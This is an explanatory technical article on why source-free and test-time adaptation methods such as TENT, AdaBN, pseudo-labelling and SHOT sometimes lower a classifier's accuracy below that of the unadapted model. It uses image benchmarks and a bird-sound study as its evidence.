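# When adaptation hurts: why source-free and test-time adaptation can do worse than leaving a model unchanged

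## What it means to adapt a model without labels, and what counts as harm

Source-free domain adaptation and test-time adaptation are machine-learning techniques that adjust a trained classifier to a new kind of data, using only the classifier and unlabelled examples of the new data. Classifiers commonly lose accuracy when the data they are used on differ from their training data. For example, a network trained on clear photographs makes more mistakes on blurred ones. Labelling new examples and retraining would usually recover much of the lost accuracy, but labels are slow and expensive to collect. The two techniques often raise accuracy a great deal on standard image benchmarks, but they sometimes lower it on other data.

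*In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Denton and colleagues, 2023) reports one such case, in a network trained to recognise bird species by sound. The training data were about 675,000 public recordings, each aimed at a particular bird. The test recordings came from Sapsucker Woods, a sanctuary in Ithaca, New York, where microphones had picked up whatever was audible. The unchanged network scored 53.0 out of 100 on mean average precision, which is high when the species present in a recording rank near the top of the network's list. After adaptation with TENT, a widely used method introduced in *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), it scored 20.2.

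### Source, target and the settings for adaptation

Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, define a domain as a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and labels y, which describes how often each input occurs with each label. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the source model is the classifier trained on that data, before any adaptation. The target domain is the new, unlabelled data on which someone wants to use the model. Direct transfer means running the source model on the target domain unchanged. It needs no extra computation or tuning, so it is the baseline that adaptation must beat.

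Ordinary unsupervised domain adaptation trains on labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples together, so the source labels keep correcting the model as it adapts. But keeping the source data is often impractical. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) notes that the data may be private, as with hospital records, or much larger than the model. In one of its benchmarks, the source images take up 7,885 megabytes and the trained model takes up 173.

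Source-free domain adaptation (SFDA) therefore starts from the source model alone. In an offline phase, the method goes over a set of unlabelled target data, usually several times, before it is evaluated. Boudiaf and colleagues adapt on 75% of each target dataset and evaluate on the other 25%. The survey by Liang and colleagues instead defines the task as predicting labels for the same examples used for adaptation.

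Test-time adaptation (TTA) adjusts the model on the examples it has to predict, usually batch by batch as they arrive. Online adaptation carries its changes from one batch to the next, so a bad update can affect all later predictions. Episodic adaptation resets the model to its source version after each batch.

Most methods can run online or offline, and the choice affects the result. Wang and colleagues used TENT to adapt a digit classifier trained on photographed house numbers to handwritten digits. Without adaptation, the classifier had an error rate of 18.2%. One online pass reduced it to 12.5%. One offline pass, with predictions made afterwards, reduced it to 10.0%.

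Test-time training, unlike TTA, changes the original training. The developer adds a second task that needs no human labels, such as recognising how far an image is rotated, and trains the network on both tasks at once. At test time, the network continues training on the second task, using the new examples. The method therefore can't be used on a model that somebody else has already trained in the normal way, whereas SFDA and TTA can in principle be applied to any finished model.

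### Three ways for data to shift

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y) is the proportion of each class. The term p(x|y) describes what members of a class look like, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) classifies shifts by which of these factors changes between source and target.

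In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a photo app trained on daylight pictures of cats and dogs might receive pictures taken at dusk. The pictures are darker, but the correct label for each one doesn't change.

In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. For example, a doctor sees a larger share of flu patients in January than in June, though flu looks the same in both months. The best diagnosis for the same symptoms can still change. Suppose every patient has either flu or a cold, and 80% of flu patients and 20% of cold patients have a fever. If 10% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has flu with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If half of patients have flu, that probability rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%.

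The relation between input and label can also change, so that p(y|x) differs while p(x) stays the same. Xiao and Snoek call this concept shift. For example, if a school raises its pass mark, an exam script that would have passed last year could now fail.

Unlabelled data can reveal only some kinds of shift. In a pure concept shift, the target inputs have exactly the same distribution as the source inputs, so no method can respond to the change from those inputs alone. Covariate shift and label shift both normally alter p(x), but they can be hard to tell apart without labels. A batch of unusually dark pictures may have been taken in poor light, or it may contain many black cats. An adaptation method therefore has to make some assumption about which shift has occurred. According to Xiao and Snoek, the large majority of test-time methods address covariate shift. Real data often mix the types.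 The Sapsucker Woods recordings, for example, had more background noise than the training recordings and a different, much smaller set of species.

### Softmax, entropy and batch normalisation

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores a₁, …, a_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(a_k) / Σᵢ exp(aᵢ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising one class lowers the others. A recording can contain several bird species or none, so the bird classifier instead gives each species a separate probability of being present, and all of them can be close to zero.

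Prediction entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

The entropy of the three probabilities above is about 0.83, using natural logarithms. It would be 1.10 if all three classes were equally likely, and zero if one class had all the probability. Entropy is attractive for adaptation because computing it requires no labels. Wang and colleagues also found that, on corrupted images, low-entropy predictions were more often correct. But entropy does not depend on which class has the probability. A prediction of 98% "dog" for a photograph of a cat has the same low entropy as a prediction of 98% "cat" if the remaining 2% is spread in the same way.

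Batch normalisation is a type of layer in many image networks. Inside such a network the activations are arranged in channels, each responding to some feature of the image. For every channel, the layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β that it learned in training:

output = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

Under direct transfer, the network uses the batch-normalisation statistics (means and variances) stored from its source training. If all the target images are darker than the source images, these statistics don't match the target data, and later layers receive activations outside their usual range. Several adaptation methods therefore recompute the statistics from the target batch, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the other images in the batch.

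### The image benchmarks

Much of the evidence in favour of adaptation comes from a few image collections. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced two of them, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, made by corrupting existing test images with software. The software applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each, for a total of 75 conditions. ImageNet-C applies them to 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10-C to 10,000 small images in ten classes. The software changes the pixels but not the selection of images, so every condition has the same class proportions as the clean set. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the collections for testing finished networks and asked researchers not to train on them. Test-time adaptation does update the network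 on these images, though without their labels.

VisDA-C has a larger gap between its domains. *VisDA* (Peng, Usman and colleagues, 2017) combines 152,397 source images rendered from 3D models with 55,388 target images cropped from real photographs, in the same 12 classes. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced Office-Home, which contains about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday objects in four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Adapting from each domain to each of the other three gives 12 tasks.

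The gains on these collections are large. TENT cut the error on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity from 40.8% to 14.3%. SHOT, the source-free method of Liang and colleagues, raised average accuracy from 60.2% to 71.8% on Office-Home and from 46.6% to 82.9% on VisDA-C.

The collections are also alike in ways that may favour adaptation. Every image has exactly one label. The classes are mostly balanced, partly by design. Peng and colleagues kept 4,000 of more than 120,000 crops of people, although their target set still has 10,401 cars and 2,075 knives. In the two corruption benchmarks the shift is artificial. The order of the images is usually artificial too. Researchers such as Wang and colleagues shuffle the test set, so a typical batch contains a mixture of classes, whereas a batch from a fixed camera or microphone may not.

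### Measuring harm

Harm is a matter of sign. For a given source model, target dataset and metric, the effect of adaptation is

Δ = score after adaptation − score under direct transfer

and adaptation does harm when Δ is negative. At Sapsucker Woods Δ was −32.8 points. With error rates the sign flips. Wang and colleagues reported a case of harm in the paper that introduced TENT: going from handwritten digits to house numbers, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%, so in terms of accuracy Δ was −8.5 points.

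The adapted and unadapted scores have to come from the same source model. On VisDA-C, Boudiaf and colleagues measured 51.8% for direct transfer and 50.2% after pseudo-labelling, which trains a model on its own guesses, so adaptation did slight harm. Compared with the 46.6% that Liang and colleagues reported for their own source model, the same 50.2% would look like a gain. The choice of metric can also affect whether adaptation appears harmful. When Boudiaf and colleagues only re-estimated the batch-normalisation statistics at Sapsucker Woods, precision averaged over recordings fell from 53.0 to 49.3, while precision averaged over species rose slightly, from 33.7 to 34.2.

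Averages over many conditions raise a further difficulty. The figures in this table are invented:

| Condition | Direct transfer (%) | After adaptation (%) | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Motion blur | 65 | 77 | +12 |
| Light fog | 90 | 88 | −2 |
| Slightly brighter images | 94 | 92 | −2 |
| Unbalanced classes | 80 | 72 | −8 |
| **Average** | **73.8** | **79.8** | **+6.0** |

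Adaptation improves the average by six points but does harm in three of the five conditions. Someone whose camera is used mostly in light fog would do better to leave the model unchanged.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, found a milder version of this pattern in real data. They ran TENT on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, restarting from the source model for each. Accuracy rose by 13.29 points on average but fell in six conditions, a harm rate of 8%. These six were mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast and focus, on which the source model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small. TENT lowered accuracy by 1.14 points at the lowest level of brightness change, but raised it by almost 40 under the most severe impulse noise. On this benchmark, adapting is therefore likely to help when images are heavily corrupted,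 but likely to do slight harm when they are nearly clean.

Even within a single condition, adaptation can also reduce accuracy on some classes while raising the average. SHOT raised the VisDA-C average by 36 points, but accuracy on cars fell from 67.6% to 57.3%, and accuracy on motorcycles fell by 1.5 points.

Collapse is a more drastic failure than harm, and researchers use the word in two senses. In the first, the model's outputs become nearly the same for every input. Liang and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every image receives the same class with full confidence. Entropy is then zero, the best possible value for a method that minimises it. In the second sense, accuracy falls and stays below direct transfer as adaptation goes on. Guha Majumdar and Saha looked for this decline over 256 consecutive batches without a reset and did not find it. A model can collapse in the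 first sense but not the second. With ten equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer is right only 10% of the time, so the collapse is obvious from its accuracy. But if one class makes up 90% of the target data, a model that always names that class is right 90% of the time, which may well be better than direct transfer.

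## How batch-norm re-estimation, TENT, pseudo-labelling and SHOT work

Batch-norm re-estimation only replaces some stored numbers in the source model. TENT, pseudo-labelling and SHOT train the model on the target data by gradient descent. They compute a loss, a number that should be low when the predictions are good, and change the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. In ordinary training, the loss compares the predictions with correct labels. Without those labels, these three methods compute the loss from the model's own outputs, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the predictions are right.

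### Batch-norm re-estimation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) introduced this method as AdaBN (adaptive batch normalisation) in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*. They hypothesised that a network's weights hold what it has learned about the classes, while its batch-normalisation statistics reflect the domain. As a first check, they fed a trained network batches of 64 images, with each batch taken from either Caltech-256 or a set of Bing image search results covering the same classes. A linear classifier could tell almost perfectly which collection a batch came from, using only the means and variances in a single layer.

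AdaBN runs the target images through the network and, for every channel, computes the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the activations. These replace the source statistics μ_s and σ_s, so the layer now computes

output = γ (x − μ_t) / σ_t + β

The learned scale γ, the shift β and all the other weights stay as they were. There is no loss and no training.

Suppose a channel responds to bright areas, and its activations had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on the source images. On darker target images, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, so an activation of 4 is above average. Normalizing it with the source statistics gives (4 − 5) / 2 = −0.5, so later layers receive a below-average value. Normalizing it with the target statistics gives (4 − 3) / 1 = 1, the same value that an activation of 7 had on the source images.

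Li and colleagues computed the statistics from the whole target set. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposes computing them from each test batch at the moment of prediction, which suits data that arrive over time. But a small batch gives unreliable statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mixed them with the source statistics:

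μ = N/(N + n) · μ_s + n/(N + n) · μ_t

They mixed the variances in the same way. Here n is the number of images in the batch, and N sets how much weight the source statistics keep. With N = 16 and a batch of eight images, the source statistics have two thirds of the weight. Even with N = 0, a standard 50-layer network needed only about eight images per batch to beat direct transfer on ImageNet-C, and the benefit levelled off at 16 to 32 images.

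Schneider and colleagues point out that batch-norm re-estimation works fully only if the shift appears as a change in the means and variances of the activations. A corruption that affects every image in the same way may come close to meeting this condition, but a change from photographs to drawings may not. The target images also need roughly the same mixture of classes as the source images, because the statistics depend on what the images show as well as how they look.

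AdaBN's early results were uneven. Li and colleagues tested it on Office-31, a set of photographs of 31 kinds of office objects in three domains. Average accuracy over the six tasks rose from 75.5% to 76.7%, with gains in three tasks and losses of half a point or less in the other three. The gains were much larger when they applied AdaBN to a network trained on one satellite's images and used it to find clouds in images from two others. The overlap between the predicted and true cloud areas rose from 39.0% to 64.5% for one satellite and from 14.5% to 29.7% for the other.

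### TENT

TENT re-estimates the statistics from each batch and then adds a training step. Wang and colleagues process each batch as follows:

1. Compute the batch-normalisation statistics from the batch. TENT discards the source statistics entirely.
2. Predict the class probabilities for every image in the batch. These are the model's answers.
3. Compute the average entropy of the predictions, where p_ik is the probability of class k for image i:

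   L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_k p_ik log p_ik

4. Change γ and β in every batch-normalisation layer by a small step that lowers L, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step:

   γ ← γ − η ∂L/∂γ  and  β ← β − η ∂L/∂β

5. Move on to the next batch with the new γ and β.

The update comes after the prediction, so in online use a batch can only influence the answers for later batches.

The parameters γ and β make up less than 1% of the network. Wang and colleagues kept the rest fixed because the weights are the only remaining record of the source data, and large changes could destroy what the model has learned. When they let TENT update every parameter, it never did better than the unchanged source model.

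TENT also needs more than one image at a time. With a single image, it can minimize entropy trivially by giving all the probability to the class that is already most likely. The images in a batch share the same γ and β, so a change to them has to lower the entropy of many predictions at once. This makes the trivial solution harder to reach, but the model can still collapse to predicting one class for every image.

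Making predictions more confident improves them only under certain conditions. The usual justification is the cluster assumption, which is that examples of the same class lie close together in the network's internal representation, with few examples between classes. As Boudiaf and colleagues explain, lowering the entropy pushes the boundaries between predicted classes out of the dense regions. Suppose a boundary runs through a cluster of cat pictures, so that some are labelled "cat" and others "dog". Moving the boundary to the nearest gap will probably give the whole cluster the label that most of its pictures already have. That would correct the errors if the label is "cat", but make every prediction in the cluster wrong if it is "dog".

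### Pseudo-labelling

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, developed pseudo-labelling for a different problem, in which a network has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones from the same domain. For each unlabelled example, the class with the highest predicted probability serves as the label ŷ. The network then trains on the usual classification loss, which for a softmax classifier is

loss = −log p_ŷ

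Lee recomputed the pseudo-labels at every update while also training on the true labels. The unlabelled examples started with zero weight and gained it gradually, so the network learned from the true labels before it began to train on its own guesses. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, adding the unlabelled ones cut the error from 21.89% to 16.15%.

Source-free adaptation has no true labels, so the model trains only on guessed ones. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes this version of pseudo-labelling with two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The teacher starts as the source model and labels the target data. The student trains on those labels for one epoch, a full pass over the data. The teacher is then updated from the student, and the process repeats.

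Many versions of pseudo-labelling train only on examples whose top probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9. This is meant to remove wrong labels, but it can also discard much of the data, which Rusak and colleagues say lowers performance in itself. Someone also has to choose the threshold without target labels.

Pseudo-labelling does not specify which parameters to train. Lee trained the whole network, while Rusak and colleagues changed only γ and β in most of their experiments. The form of the labels varies too, and *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) describes their construction as a central idea in much of the work on test-time adaptation. A hard pseudo-label names one class. A soft pseudo-label keeps all of the teacher's probabilities q_k, and the loss becomes

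loss = −Σ_k q_k log p_k

If the teacher copies the student after every update, q always equals p and this expression is the entropy. Rusak and colleagues therefore treat TENT's loss as soft pseudo-labelling with an instantly updated teacher. Pseudo-labelling and TENT rely on the same cluster assumption, and both need a source model that is mostly right. If a threshold is used, the model needs to be right mainly on the examples that pass it.

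### SHOT

Liang and colleagues divide the network into a feature extractor g, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier h, which turns the features into class scores. SHOT freezes h and trains all of g. The frozen classifier still contains information about where the features of each source class lay, so training g is meant to move the features of the target images to matching places.

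Without source data, SHOT can't compare the two sets of features directly. Liang and colleagues instead asked what the outputs would look like if the features did match. Each prediction should be confident, and the predictions should differ from one another across the dataset. The loss has one term for each of these conditions and a third for pseudo-labels:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) − H(p̄) − λ (1/n) Σᵢ log p_i,ŷᵢ

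The first term is the average entropy, as in TENT. The second subtracts H(p̄), the entropy of the average prediction p̄, so a higher H(p̄) lowers the loss. H(p̄) is highest when p̄ gives every class the same probability and close to zero when every image receives the same class, so this balance term discourages collapse. The third term is the pseudo-label loss, whose weight λ was 0.3 in most of the experiments and 0.1 for digits.

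SHOT does not simply use each image's top class as its pseudo-label. Liang and colleagues were concerned about images whose top class is only slightly ahead, for example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, because training could push such an image firmly into the wrong class. SHOT therefore compares each image with the rest of the target set:

1. For each class k, compute a centroid. This is an average of the features of all target images, in which each image counts in proportion to its predicted probability of belonging to the class:

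   c_k = Σᵢ p_ik g(xᵢ) / Σᵢ p_ik

2. Give each image the label of the nearest centroid. SHOT uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of features and ignores their length.
3. Recompute each centroid as the plain average of the images that now have its label, and assign the labels once more.

SHOT repeats this at the start of every epoch, then trains g in batches of 64 images, for up to 15 epochs. This takes much more computation than TENT's single update per batch.

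SHOT needs clusters that match the classes, and a source model accurate enough to place most centroids in the right cluster. Its balance term also relies on all classes being equally common. Liang and colleagues left the term out when the target domain lacked some of the source classes. According to Liang and colleagues' survey of test-time adaptation, some later methods use known or estimated class proportions instead of equal ones.

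SHOT also adjusts the source training, for example by slightly softening the labels, which helps the classes form tight, well-separated clusters. It can work without these changes. Starting from a publicly available network trained on ImageNet, SHOT raised accuracy on a set of Caltech photographs from 69.7% to 83.3%.

### One batch through the three losses

The following example uses invented numbers. A model that distinguishes cats, dogs and rabbits receives three photographs and predicts:

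| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Rabbit | Entropy | Hard pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 | cat |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.94 | cat |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | rabbit |
| **Average prediction** | **0.47** | **0.25** | **0.28** | **1.06** | |

TENT's loss is the mean of the three entropies, 0.79. The pseudo-label loss is the mean of −log 0.80, −log 0.50 and −log 0.70, which is 0.42. A threshold of 0.6 would exclude photograph 2. SHOT's first two terms add up to the mean entropy minus the entropy of the average prediction, 0.79 − 1.06 = −0.27.

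Now suppose training makes the model confident, so that it gives each photograph a probability of 0.98 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others. The next table compares three ways this could happen. The pseudo-labels stay at cat, cat and rabbit throughout.

| Predicted classes | TENT's loss | Pseudo-label loss | Entropy of the average prediction | SHOT's first two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
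| Before adaptation | 0.79 | 0.42 | 1.06 | −0.27 |
| cat, cat, rabbit | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.69 | −0.58 |
| cat, cat, cat | 0.11 | 1.55 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| cat, dog, rabbit | 0.11 | 1.55 | 1.10 | −0.99 |

TENT's loss is the same for all three outcomes, including the one in which every photograph is classified as a cat. Which outcome TENT moves towards depends on the initial predictions and on how changes in γ and β affect them. The pseudo-label loss is lowest when the model keeps its original predictions and assigns them higher probability. SHOT's first two terms are lowest when each class is predicted once. That outcome labels photograph 2 as a dog, which is an improvement if the photograph does show a dog but an error if it shows a cat.

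The centroids can change the pseudo-labels. Suppose the features of the three photographs are (4, 1), (2, 3) and (−3, 2). The cat centroid is

c_cat = [0.80 · (4, 1) + 0.50 · (2, 3) + 0.10 · (−3, 2)] / 1.40 ≈ (2.8, 1.8)

The same calculation gives centroids of about (1.1, 2.3) for dogs and (−2.0, 2.1) for rabbits. Photograph 2 has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the cat centroid and 0.99 with the dog centroid, so SHOT labels it "dog", although the model's top class was "cat". The balance term and the pseudo-label term both favour the outcome "cat, dog, rabbit", while the average entropy is the same for all three outcomes.

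If the centroids had instead confirmed "cat" for photograph 2, the pseudo-labels would have favoured "cat" while the preference for balance still favoured "dog". With λ = 0.3, the full loss would be −0.57 for cat, cat, rabbit and −0.52 for cat, dog, rabbit, so the pseudo-labels would narrowly outweigh the preference for balance.

### The results that made the methods popular

TENT was appealing because it needed one pass over the test data and no change to the source training. The error rates below come from Wang and colleagues and are all for offline adaptation. CIFAR-100-C is a 100-class version of CIFAR-10-C, and both CIFAR rows are for the highest severity. In the digit tasks, the source model was trained on photographed house numbers.

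| Target data | Direct transfer (% error) | Re-estimated statistics (% error) | TENT (% error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Handwritten digits (USPS) | 19.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimating the statistics accounted for 23.5 points of TENT's 26.5-point gain. Entropy minimisation added the other three, but it produced most of the gain on the MNIST digits. Pseudo-labelling's error on the corrupted images fell between those of re-estimation alone and TENT, at 15.7% on CIFAR-10-C and 41.2% on CIFAR-100-C.

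TENT also set a record on ImageNet-C, with an online error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimated statistics and 47.4% for a network trained on noisy and artificially stylised images to make it more robust. But Wang and colleagues found no improvement on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets that other researchers had made by repeating the original collection procedures. The source models made more errors on them than on the original test sets, so there was some shift, but no artificial corruption.

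Liang and colleagues reported how SHOT's accuracy changed when they used different parts of the loss. The first column of their results is for Office, also called Office-31.

| Loss | Office (%) | Office-Home (%) | VisDA-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct transfer) | 79.3 | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| Entropy only | 83.5 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Entropy and balance | 87.3 | 70.5 | 80.4 |
| Top-class pseudo-labels only | 83.0 | 64.1 | 76.6 |
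| Centroid pseudo-labels only | 87.6 | 68.9 | 80.7 |
| Full SHOT | 88.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 |

Entropy minimisation alone lowered accuracy on Office-Home by 4.7 points. Adding the balance term turned this into a gain of 10.3 points. Both terms act on the feature extractor here, so the result doesn't carry over directly to TENT, which changes far fewer parameters. Results also depend heavily on the implementation. Top-class pseudo-labels gained 30 points on VisDA-C in this experiment, whereas the version that Boudiaf and colleagues tested on the same dataset did slightly worse than direct transfer.

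Later tests under a common protocol reproduced the gains on corrupted images. Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, report that accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity was 18.2% without adaptation, 31.7% with re-estimated statistics, 43.8% with TENT and 45.1% with SHOT. On Office-Home, however, re-estimating the statistics reduced accuracy slightly, from 59.8% to 59.3%. Yu and colleagues suggest that shifts between natural image collections change the means and variances less than artificial corruptions do, in which case replacing the statistics corrects little.

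### What each method assumes about the target data

The standard benchmarks satisfy many of the conditions that the methods need. The table lists four of these conditions. The entries for pseudo-labelling apply to versions that leave the batch-normalisation statistics unchanged. Versions that re-estimate the statistics from each batch, such as the one Wang and colleagues test, also have the requirements in the first column.

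| Assumption | Re-estimation (AdaBN) | TENT | Pseudo-labelling | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters in the target data match the classes | Not needed, but the shift must appear in the means and variances | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Class proportions are roughly balanced | They should resemble those of the source data | They should resemble those of the source data | Not required by the loss, though common classes can dominate the labels | Needed for the balance term |
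| Each batch contains a mixture of classes | Needed if the statistics come from single batches | Needed | Not required by the loss | Needed for the balance term; shuffling the stored data helps |
| The source model is mostly right | Not needed, because the method doesn't use predictions | Needed, especially for confident predictions | Needed for the examples it trains on | Needed to place the centroids in the right clusters |

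## Bird recordings: a test outside vision where adapted models fell below the original

Recordings of wild birds don't meet several conditions that the four methods need. A few species make most of the calls, several birds may sing at the same time, and wind or rain can drown them out. Boudiaf and colleagues used such recordings to test whether the gains on images carry over to a very different kind of data.

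### The recordings and the source model

The source model was an EfficientNet-B1, a fairly small image network. Boudiaf and colleagues turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong the sound is at each pitch and moment, so that the network could process it. They trained the model on recordings of 10,932 species from Xeno-Canto, a collection of wild bird recordings contributed by people around the world. Each recording's main label names the species the recordist was targeting, although other species may be singing in the background. They trained their own model because the public versions of BirdNET, the most comprehensive existing classifier they knew of, had already been trained on many of the recordings they needed for testing.

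The target recordings are soundscapes, in which a microphone picks up everything within range. They come from six test sites and a seventh site, High Sierras, used only to choose settings.

| Site | Hours | Species | Labelled species per clip | Species with fewer than 50 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Nevada, California | 33 | 56 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Powdermill, Pennsylvania | 6 | 48 | 3.2 | 0% |
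| Hawai'i | 51 | 27 | 1.5 | 44% |
| Caples Creek, California | 6 | 78 | 1.4 | 10% |
| Sapsucker Woods, New York | 285 | 96 | 1.5 | 3% |
| Colombia | 8 | 63 | 1.4 | 6% |
| High Sierras (tuning only) | 34 | 19 | 1.2 | 5% |

Hawai'i has few bird species, but the source model had little training data for almost half of them. Some, such as the endangered honeycreepers, live nowhere else.

Boudiaf and colleagues cut the soundscapes into five-second clips and dropped every clip in which the annotators had marked no bird. In real monitoring, there are no labels for discarding empty clips, and many clips may be empty. Sydorskyi and Gonçalves, in *Tackling Domain Shift in Bird Audio Classification*, used their own model to estimate that about 54% of the recordings in a later Colombian collection contained no identifiable species.

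### How the study scored and tuned the methods

The main score is mean average precision (mAP). For each clip, the network ranks all species by their predicted probability. For each species present in the clip and ranked at position r, the precision is the share of the top r species that are present. The clip's score is the mean of these precisions, and mAP is the mean score over all clips.

Suppose a clip contains a robin and a wren, and the network ranks them first and fourth. The robin's precision is 1/1. The wren's is 2/4, because two of the top four species are present. The clip's score is the average of the two, 0.75, or 75 on the scale used here.

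The study also reports cmAP, a class-averaged version that ranks the clips for each species instead of the species for each clip. It then averages over species, so a rare bird counts as much as a common one. Both scores depend only on the order of the predictions, so neither would change if adaptation halved every probability.

Without target labels to guide the choice of settings, Boudiaf and colleagues tuned every method on the labelled High Sierras recordings and used the chosen settings at all six test sites. They ran about 200 experiments per method. For pseudo-labelling, they tried 192 combinations of three learning rates, four confidence thresholds and four yes-or-no choices, such as whether to train the whole network or only the batch-normalisation parameters. The test scores are averages over five runs.

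### Results at the six sites

The table shows mAP for direct transfer and the four methods explained earlier.

| Site | Direct transfer | Re-estimated statistics | TENT | Pseudo-labelling | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Sierras (tuning) | 63.8 | 53.0 | 53.5 | 72.0 | 67.5 |
| Sierra Nevada | 56.2 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 62.8 | 57.8 |
| Powdermill | 50.9 | 38.8 | 46.6 | 57.8 | 53.7 |
| Hawai'i | 51.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 28.0 | 57.7 |
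| Caples Creek | 48.7 | 41.8 | 43.7 | 54.0 | 52.1 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 53.0 | 49.3 | 20.2 | 38.6 | 43.9 |
| Colombia | 46.6 | 43.8 | 45.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 |

TENT and re-estimating the statistics both reduced performance at every site, including the one used for tuning. Boudiaf and colleagues searched over settings and found none that made either method better than direct transfer at any site, so a poor choice of settings probably doesn't explain the drop.

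They attribute TENT's failure mainly to entropy minimisation, which can drive the probabilities of all species towards zero when the model is allowed to predict no species. The table suggests that this explains only part of the failure. At every site except Sapsucker Woods, TENT scored slightly higher than re-estimation alone, so most of the harm at those sites may have come from replacing the statistics, with entropy minimisation recovering a little of the loss. At Sapsucker Woods, re-estimation lowered the score by less than four points and TENT lowered it by almost 33. The comparison is rough, because the tuning could have selected different settings for the two methods.

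Pseudo-labelling gained 8.2 points on High Sierras, the tuning site, and between 1.0 and 6.9 points at four test sites. But with the same settings, it lost 23.8 points at Hawai'i and 14.4 at Sapsucker Woods. SHOT gained at four sites, tied with direct transfer in Colombia and lost 9.1 points at Sapsucker Woods. Tests on High Sierras alone would have suggested that both methods help everywhere.

SHOT's gain at Hawai'i also depends on the metric. Its mAP rose by 5.9 points, but its cmAP fell from 33.2 to 29.1. The adapted model got better at ranking the species within a typical clip but worse at finding clips of the average species. For a survey of rare honeycreepers, the drop in cmAP could matter more.

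The study also included two other published methods. NRC trains the model to give similar predictions to examples with similar features. It gained at five sites and lost 14.0 points at Hawai'i. DUST runs the network several times with random noise and trains only on pseudo-labels that stay stable. Triantafillou and Boudiaf (2023) state in a summary for a general audience, *In search of a generalizable method for source-free domain adaptation*, that no existing method consistently beat the source model. The mAP results don't quite support this, because DUST beat direct transfer at all six sites, by 0.3 to 9.2 points. On cmAP, however, it did worse than direct transfer at five of the six.

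### Removing the overlapping birds

Bird clips, unlike the benchmark images, can have several labels. To find out how much this mattered, Boudiaf and colleagues removed every recording with more than one labelled bird, which let them use a softmax in place of the separate probabilities. The next table gives accuracy in percent.

| Site | Direct transfer | Re-estimated statistics | TENT | Pseudo-labelling | SHOT |
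|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Nevada | 29.9 | 14.2 | 7.3 | 60.2 | 23.9 |
| Powdermill | 51.4 | 30.9 | 74.3 | 93.1 | 15.2 |
| Hawai'i | 24.0 | 13.0 | 29.9 | 50.0 | 6.8 |
| Caples Creek | 15.4 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 17.6 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 33.5 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 58.7 | 21.9 |
| Colombia | 19.6 | 14.2 | 5.0 | 24.0 | 18.9 |

Pseudo-labelling now helped at every site. At Hawai'i, where it had done the most damage, it more than doubled accuracy. TENT improved on direct transfer at Powdermill and Hawai'i but still failed badly at the other four sites. Re-estimation again reduced accuracy at every site. SHOT did worse relative to direct transfer than before. It reduced accuracy at five sites, including from 24.0% to 6.8% at Hawai'i and from 51.4% to 15.2% at Powdermill.

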